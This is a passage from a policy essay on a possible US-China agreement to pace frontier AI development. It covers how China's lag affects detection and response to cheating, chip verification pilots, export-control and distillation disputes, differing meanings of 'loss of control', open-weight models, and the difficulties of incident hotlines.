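### How the lag changes the problem

Suppose that both countries stop training more capable models, and China secretly starts again. The United States stays ahead if

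detection time + response time < the time China needs to catch up.

If Washington takes three months to discover the violation and two more to respond, a seven-month lag leaves it two months to spare, but with a three-month lag China catches up two months before the response takes effect. These detection and response times are only illustrative, but both lags are close to recent estimates. The seven-month lag is probably the better guide, because it is close to the average time Chinese developers have taken to beat an American record.

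A longer lag also makes imperfect inspections more useful. If responding to a violation takes two months, a seven-month lag leaves five months to detect it, and a three-month lag leaves one. If inspectors checked once a month and had an even chance of finding the violation each time, their chance of finding it in time would be about 97 percent with the longer lag and 50 percent with the shorter one.

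Monitoring can help even if it never finds the secret project, because a project that has to stay small to avoid detection will probably move more slowly. At half speed, China would need six months to cover a three-month lag, so the five-month response would again be quick enough.

The leader's response must also be fast. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the quickest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and that the fastest planned construction of a much larger, gigawatt-scale one would take 12 months. If Washington had to build a data centre before it could respond, three months of detection and four of construction would use up the whole seven-month lag. American companies would therefore want to keep their existing data centres during a pause, perhaps by using them to serve customers, but Beijing would see those data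 centres as a way for the United States to break the agreement quickly.

If the United States cheats, China has no comparable margin, because the American lead starts to grow on the first day. If China also needed five months to detect the violation and respond, and then advanced at the American pace, the lead would grow from seven months to 12. Whether China could accept that risk depends on how large a lead would be decisive, which nobody knows. Gan assumes that China would have 12 months before a secret American advance became decisive, and notes that an agreement would fail sooner if that period shrank as chips accumulated.

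China would therefore have good reason to ask for stricter checks, such as permanent inspectors and continuous monitoring in American data centres. American companies would find these checks the most threatening, because they have the most valuable methods to hide. Even if both sides had the same inspection rights, each would see the arrangement as unequal.

Being ahead would also not keep a country safe, because a secret project in either country could have a serious accident. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a margin based on danger instead of on which country leads. Governments would permit only models from which a skilled team would need at least two to three years to reach gravely dangerous capabilities. The idea comes from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. Such a margin would give both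 countries time to act if either cheated, but it would be extremely demanding. According to the post, it might require destroying the weights of existing models, including GPT-6. Nobody can yet measure the breakout time with much confidence.

AI-assisted research could shorten all these margins. If it doubled the speed of a secret Chinese project, the project would close a seven-month lag in three and a half months, and a five-month response would be too slow. Better models would help a cheating country most just after it resumed work, so a pause that permits more capable models needs faster inspectors.

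Cheaper monitoring could make a pause last longer. In Gan's main example, halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit from 19 months to nearly 32, while doubling it means the agreement is never worthwhile. If both countries also verifiably do more safety research, the agreement lasts about 25 months. All these periods are much shorter than the five-year pause the AI Futures Project proposes.

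Export controls may make the chips inside China harder to count, even though they make verification easier for the world as a whole by concentrating chips in fewer countries, as Scher and Thiergart argue. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes smuggling as large-scale. The owner of a smuggled chip has a strong reason not to declare it, and the manufacturer's records show the wrong buyer. Controls also encourage China to make more of its own chips, in factories that foreign inspectors do not visit. When Chinese companies lose access to rented chips abroad, they leave data centres that Washington can watch fairly easily. An agreement might have to promise not to punish anyone for declaring a smuggled chip, in which case Washington would have to choose between enforcing its old rules and getting an accurate count.

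### What exists in late 2026

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that a register of chips and their owners would take less than a year to set up. A secure device fitted beside existing chips would take one to two years to develop and about another year to manufacture and install. Secure new chips would take at least two years to develop and more than another year to make up most of the world's supply. A full programme that began in December 2026 would have the add-on devices in place between late 2028 and late 2029, and the new chips in most data centres no earlier than about 2030. These estimates are rough, and existing work could shorten the timelines, but the development times are still several times longer than China's lag.

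Some of that work has reached the pilot stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published after the July 2026 letter from AI employees, describes two projects. Amodo, a hardware company, is building a system that uses network taps and repeated calculations to check the work of a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is running a test site with racks of H100s, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including the failures. This is the right kind of test, because checks that work only when the operator cooperates would not stop a government from cheating. But a rack holds a few dozen chips, while a frontier data centre may have hundreds of thousands.

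Export enforcement could provide a larger trial. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that the same location checks could catch smugglers now and support an international agreement later. Washington would therefore have a reason to pay for the checks even if it never signed an agreement. Beijing might be less willing to trust a tool first used to enforce American export controls against China.

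Developing verification tools jointly could help with that distrust. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how the two countries could develop tools that both trust, and says that the available methods vary in maturity.

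Testing such tools together has a Cold War precedent. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but they argued for years about how to measure the explosions. In 1988 each let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure a blast. They agreed on stronger verification rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December. An AI version could start with a single rack of chips in a neutral country, where engineers from both sides would try to fool the tools.

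## What stands in the way of an agreement?

The American and Chinese governments have kept meeting despite new chip restrictions and accusations of theft. Reaching an agreement is harder because each side suspects the other's motives, they often mean different things by the same words, and neither has given its technical experts the authority to negotiate. China's lag makes some of these obstacles worse, but most would remain if China caught up.

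### Chips and copied models

Beijing complains most persistently about American export controls. Washington eased them in January 2026, when it began reviewing licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Since then it has mostly tightened them. On 31 May the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that they also need a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China.

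The November rule on rented computing went further. It requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk that the chips will end up in China. It also limits Chinese customers' use of foreign data centres. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) gives a threshold of 12 million TPP for some kinds of access. TPP is the unit of computing performance in American export rules, and 12 million TPP is roughly the combined performance of 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

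China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

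Washington's main complaint is distillation. Bessent floated sanctions in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, and China's commerce ministry responded by promising "all necessary measures", The Next Web reports. On 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Beijing called the accusation "groundless" (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Many Chinese commentators also think it hypocritical. They often used the phrase "the thief crying thief", according to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, because they say Anthropic trained its own models on internet data collected without permission.

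Xiao advised both governments in early September to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Washington did not follow this advice.

| American step in 2026 | Timing |
|---|---|
| Guidance on chips for Chinese-owned companies abroad (31 May) | 16 days after the Beijing summit |
| Accusation against six Chinese companies (8 September) | 12 days before the first AI talks |
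| Order that civilian agencies stop using Chinese AI (by 20 October) | Within four weeks of the Washington summit |
| Rule on rented computing (16 November) | 3 days before the Shenzhen summit |

China protested against the last three steps. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) records its objection to the October order. Chinese officials still attended the September talks, and Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. The disputes therefore seem more likely to make concessions harder to defend at home than to stop meetings.

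The negotiators left export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment out of the September talks, according to Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). This kept the discussion of AI risks from becoming another argument about trade, but it also removed the topic Beijing most wanted to discuss, so China had less reason to offer anything in return.

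Chips may also be a weaker bargaining tool than they once were. The H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy with a licence, but Bessent told CNBC in November that there had been "a paucity of orders" for it as China tried to build its own, according to AsiaOne. Offering more H200s might therefore gain Washington little. Beijing would probably care more about better chips, which Washington is least willing to sell.

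### What each side thinks the other wants

Many Chinese observers suspect that American talk of safety is a way to contain China. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a commentary account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, expressed this suspicion most clearly in a post attacking Anthropic on 30 August 2026. The account demanded that the two countries jointly distinguish genuine security threats from "mere technological competition". It also described Washington's proposed controls as an attempt to make China accept an order partly defined by American companies, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

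The demand is reasonable in principle, because without such a line Washington could treat any Chinese advance as a threat. American safety advocates have also given Beijing reason to be suspicious. Anthropic wants coordinated pacing, but Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company at a Senate hearing, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) complained that advising the US government on how to contain Chinese AI was "clearly outside its lane". Anthropic may sincerely want both a safer world and a weaker Chinese AI industry, but Chinese officials still have to judge which aim a given proposal serves.

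Chinese officials also have reason to fear American models. Before the September summit, they worried that the United States could use Anthropic's Mythos as a weapon, asked why the company would not let China use it for normal purposes, and considered a list of countermeasures (The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons*). Xiao writes that China's national vulnerability database had already reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and that Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. Each government now warns its own institutions against the other country's AI.

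Joint testing could make this suspicion worse. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese experts worry that it could become a way to gather intelligence on Chinese companies. They would probably refuse to let foreigners inspect a model's weights or code. But tests without that access would leave each side unsure whether the other was telling the truth.

American sceptics mainly fear that China would sign an agreement and break it. In *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, a Heritage Foundation paper on the Beijing summit, Harding (2026) finds it ironic that China asks both countries to keep their word while it steals American intellectual property and smuggled chips cross its borders. He is writing about US-China relations as a whole, but his argument applies to AI too.

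A 2015 agreement on hacking offers a closer test. President Barack Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions around that time, although the decline had begun before the agreement. By late 2018, American officials said China was breaking its promise. The case supports the sceptics' view that Chinese restraint may not last. But the promise may have helped keep intrusions down for a time, so the case is weaker evidence that an agreement achieves nothing.

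Other sceptics think Beijing uses talks to stall. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) summarises two Washington think tanks' versions of this view. Experts at the Council on Foreign Relations suspect that China wants to delay American restrictions while it catches up. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies thinks technology talks between the two countries have long produced little of substance despite much process.

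The complaint that the talks lack substance fits the record so far, since the governments have agreed to an incident channel without publicly defining an incident. The fear that talks delay restrictions has less support. Washington has repeatedly tightened its restrictions during talks, and nobody has shown that it would have acted faster without them. McGuire argues that the United States should hold talks and tighten controls at the same time, which is close to what it has done.

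Some former American officials reply that even fruitless talks produce useful information. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, also quotes her as saying that a country that shuts itself out loses the chance to understand a rival's vulnerability, "much less how to exploit it".

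This is a good answer to the claim that dialogue is pointless, because learning how Chinese officials test models or understand an accident would help Washington even without a deal. But Chu's remark about exploiting vulnerabilities describes what the Chinese experts fear. Talks can continue despite some intelligence gathering, as most diplomacy does, but experts will say little if they think that is the main purpose.

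### What counts as losing control?

Xi has said repeatedly that AI must stay under human control, and American experts worry about losing control of it, but they may mean different things by "control". *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, says that Chinese literature has no established definition of "loss of control". Writers generally treat it as the opposite of control, so its meaning depends on what they think control requires.

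- If control means that operators can stop a system, only something like an escaped agent counts.
- If it means that a developer knows who is using its model, publishing the weights is already a loss of control.
- If it means that a model's answers obey the law, a chatbot that discusses a banned political subject is out of control.

American experts usually think of an escaped AI agent, while a Chinese regulator whose main job is to police online content might think first of a chatbot. These examples are illustrative, but the Center for American Progress, citing Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, notes that Chinese writers use many definitions.

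Translation adds to the confusion, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. In Xinhua's English report from Shenzhen, Xi calls for the two countries to guard against the "security risks" of AI. An American reader might think of hackers and spies, but "safety risks" would be an equally natural translation and would suggest accidents.

The two sides also disagree about who should lead the discussion. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts think China already has a fairly complete system of AI rules, and ask why the United States, which has no basic federal AI law, should set the agenda. American experts answer that state laws and consumer protection rules already apply to AI, and that extreme risks need attention before a catastrophe.

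Xiao suggests that the governments could show goodwill by working on child protection, jobs and education, which may be the least politically sensitive subjects. Early success there could make later talks easier, but these subjects could also fill the agenda while having little to do with preventing a catastrophe.

Official Chinese documents now provide some common ground. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points to the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025. The framework covers loss of control and the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it grades risks by severity. Even if negotiators never agree on what "control" means, they could also list the specific events that require a warning.

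### Why Beijing values open weights

Xi opened his July speech in Shanghai by calling for openness, which many people took as support for open-weight models, before turning to security. These free models help Chinese companies win users abroad, so Beijing would lose influence and revenue if it restricted them.

In mid-2026 Washington used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, and the model was off the market for weeks. Asia Society thinks this may have encouraged companies and governments in other countries to consider Chinese open models, which Washington cannot withdraw. Controls meant to keep a dangerous American model from foreigners could therefore spread Chinese models with fewer safeguards.

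The United States has not made a consistent case against open Chinese models. According to the Center for American Progress, the Trump administration reportedly considered acting against them after Kimi K3 came out, but held back after American technology companies objected. The October order applies only to federal civilian agencies, so private companies can still use the models.

Beijing could still restrict open models. Some experts thought Xi's remarks on security were a sign that it might do so if the models caused serious problems. It might accept such limits more readily as its own policy, since a demand from Washington would look like an attempt to weaken Chinese companies.

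### Who would do the work?

Even if Trump and Xi wanted an ambitious agreement, they would struggle to find the right people to negotiate it. Asia Society finds that in both countries, the government bodies that understand frontier models best have little authority, and the powerful agencies lack the expertise to test them.

CAISI has the most testing expertise in the US government, but it relies on voluntary agreements with companies and cannot block a release. It is also vulnerable to political pressure. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had been a researcher at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations. The pause was either short or incomplete, since CAISI and its British counterpart published their tests of Kimi K3 in July.

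Several other American agencies want a role. The National Security Agency has expertise in hacking, and the Office of the National Cyber Director has sought to lead. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency and laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024.

An executive order in June began to bring some of this work together. It encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before they release a model, so that agencies can test its hacking ability against a classified benchmark. Keeping the benchmark secret may be sensible, but American officials cannot easily propose a common danger threshold to China if their own is classified.

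Responsibility is just as scattered in China. The Cyberspace Administration registers models and polices content, while the industry ministry works on technical standards. The foreign ministry represents China in international AI talks but lacks technical staff and cannot give orders to the security services, the military or the economic planners. CnAISDA, which China presents as its AI safety institute, is a network of existing organisations. Some of its members test models, but the network itself does not. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on a US trade blacklist since 2025, which would make its participation awkward.

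Trade officials fill the gap for now, which has advantages. The Fudan scholars point out that the trade teams already meet often through a fairly stable channel, and that Bessent and He are senior enough to reach their presidents. But Asia Society warns that Bessent's small staff will struggle to coordinate all the American agencies that want to take part. Placing the AI dialogue within the trade consultations also exposes it to trade disputes, and if the tariff truce collapses, the AI meetings could stop too.

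Preparation has been weak on both sides. Bloomberg reported that in July Chinese officials were still asking for a clearer agenda, partly so they could decide whom to send. Xiao points out that Beijing had not published its own aims for the dialogue, which left Washington to propose most of the topics.

More staff and clearer responsibilities would solve much of this, but not quickly. Asia Society expects it to take at least one to two years to build a system in which experts compare tests while diplomatic and national security officials supervise. It suggests that biological and nuclear risks may be easier to start with than cybersecurity, because each government already suspects the other of hacking it. The US Energy Department's laboratories also have relevant experience.

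Researchers need places to meet while the governments organise themselves. Xiao recommends meeting online or in third countries, because some researchers fear that joining a discussion in good faith could make future travel or academic exchanges harder. Asia Society reports that American officials, including CAISI's, have not seriously engaged with China's AI safety researchers. These officials could start talking to them without waiting for a presidential agreement.

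### Politics and business at home

The Trump administration entered office opposed to most AI regulation, and Trump still says he does not want guardrails to endanger the American lead. But in practice his administration has become more willing to intervene. The Center for American Progress describes the administration's unpublished framework for reviewing models as a "secret, de facto licensing system", and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. A government that restricts its own companies' models can more credibly ask another government to do the same, but only if it is willing to share its rules with that government.

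Congress is another obstacle to a binding agreement. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. A president can make a looser agreement alone, but the next president can abandon it. China therefore has reason to prefer small commitments that would still be useful after a change of US administration.

Trump may also see more political benefit in other deals. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, said that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that a farm deal could help Trump after Republican losses in the November midterm elections (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Larger soybean orders are also more visible to voters than a successful incident channel, which may only prevent a crisis they never hear about.

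Companies press Washington for different policies. Harding writes that Anthropic lobbies for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia wants to sell its chips in China and, as of the May summit, was seeking Beijing's approval to sell the H200 there. The government has been divided as well. Bessent described differences between the Treasury and Commerce departments over chip restrictions, then played them down in November. Chinese negotiators may reasonably wonder whether a promise from the Treasury will restrain Commerce, which writes the export rules.

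The AI companies are missing from the official talks. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told Lim and Kok that an alert system would do little to reduce competition, because companies in both countries would keep pressing for an advantage. Moonshot would hesitate to delay a release if Alibaba or Z.ai could take its customers, just as Anthropic would worry about OpenAI. This rivalry discourages voluntary restraint, but it is also a reason to want common rules, which could help if both governments imposed the same delay on all their companies at once.

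### Will anyone answer the phone?

The United States and China already had a presidential hotline in May 1999, when American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Lim and Kok write that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. President Bill Clinton did not speak to President Jiang Zemin for about a week. The Americans blamed an outdated map, but Beijing never publicly accepted that explanation.

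The 1999 US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is a discouraging precedent for an AI incident channel because the channel would be used in a similar situation. An American mistake harms China, Washington wants to explain quickly that it was an accident, and Chinese leaders either do not answer or do not believe the explanation.

In later crises, too, American officials had trouble reaching their Chinese counterparts. In 2001, after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach a Chinese official who could discuss it. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. His ministry later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

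Such silence has two likely causes. Chinese officials may not dare to speak before their leaders have agreed on a position. Named contacts with standing permission to exchange technical facts would help with that. But Beijing may also show its anger by refusing a call, and better equipment or more staff cannot prevent this.

An AI alert can be useful even if China's leaders refuse to discuss the incident, because Chinese engineers could still act on its technical details. A message could not undo the 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade, but an AI system may still be spreading when the alert arrives, which gives the recipient a much stronger reason to read it.

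Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues that such a system requires only that the two countries recognise they are both vulnerable, not that they trust each other first. He expects designated contacts and agreed categories of incident to help establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. Harjani thinks the system would be easy to set up but doubts that the two governments would use it effectively. A few successful exchanges about minor incidents would be better evidence that they would than another promise by the presidents, since China has seldom refused to communicate when relations were calm.

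### What would change if China caught up?

The lag worsens the disputes over chips and distillation. Washington restricts chips largely to keep its lead, and China, being behind, has more to gain from copying American models than American companies have from copying Chinese ones. If the two countries were equally capable, accusations of copying would probably become less frequent or come from both sides. China would also have less reason to suspect that a proposal to slow down was meant to keep it in second place. The chip controls might remain, because Washington also wants to limit the Chinese military and could hope to regain its lead.

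Open weights might also become less of an obstacle if China caught up. A company that is behind has a strong reason to give its model away, because customers will pay more for a better one. A Chinese developer with the world's best model could charge for it and might prefer to keep the weights private. Beijing's wish for influence abroad would still favour some open releases.

Parity in AI capability would do little to remove the other obstacles. Officials would still need a common definition of loss of control, and CAISI would still lack the power to stop a release. China didn't answer American calls in 1999, when it was much weaker than the United States, or in 2023, when it was much closer in strength.

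American fear of cheating would probably grow, because the United States would no longer have months to discover a violation and respond before China overtook it. Domestic resistance to regulation could also grow. If officials already say they cannot pause because China will not, they would find it even harder to accept limits when a short delay could put China ahead.
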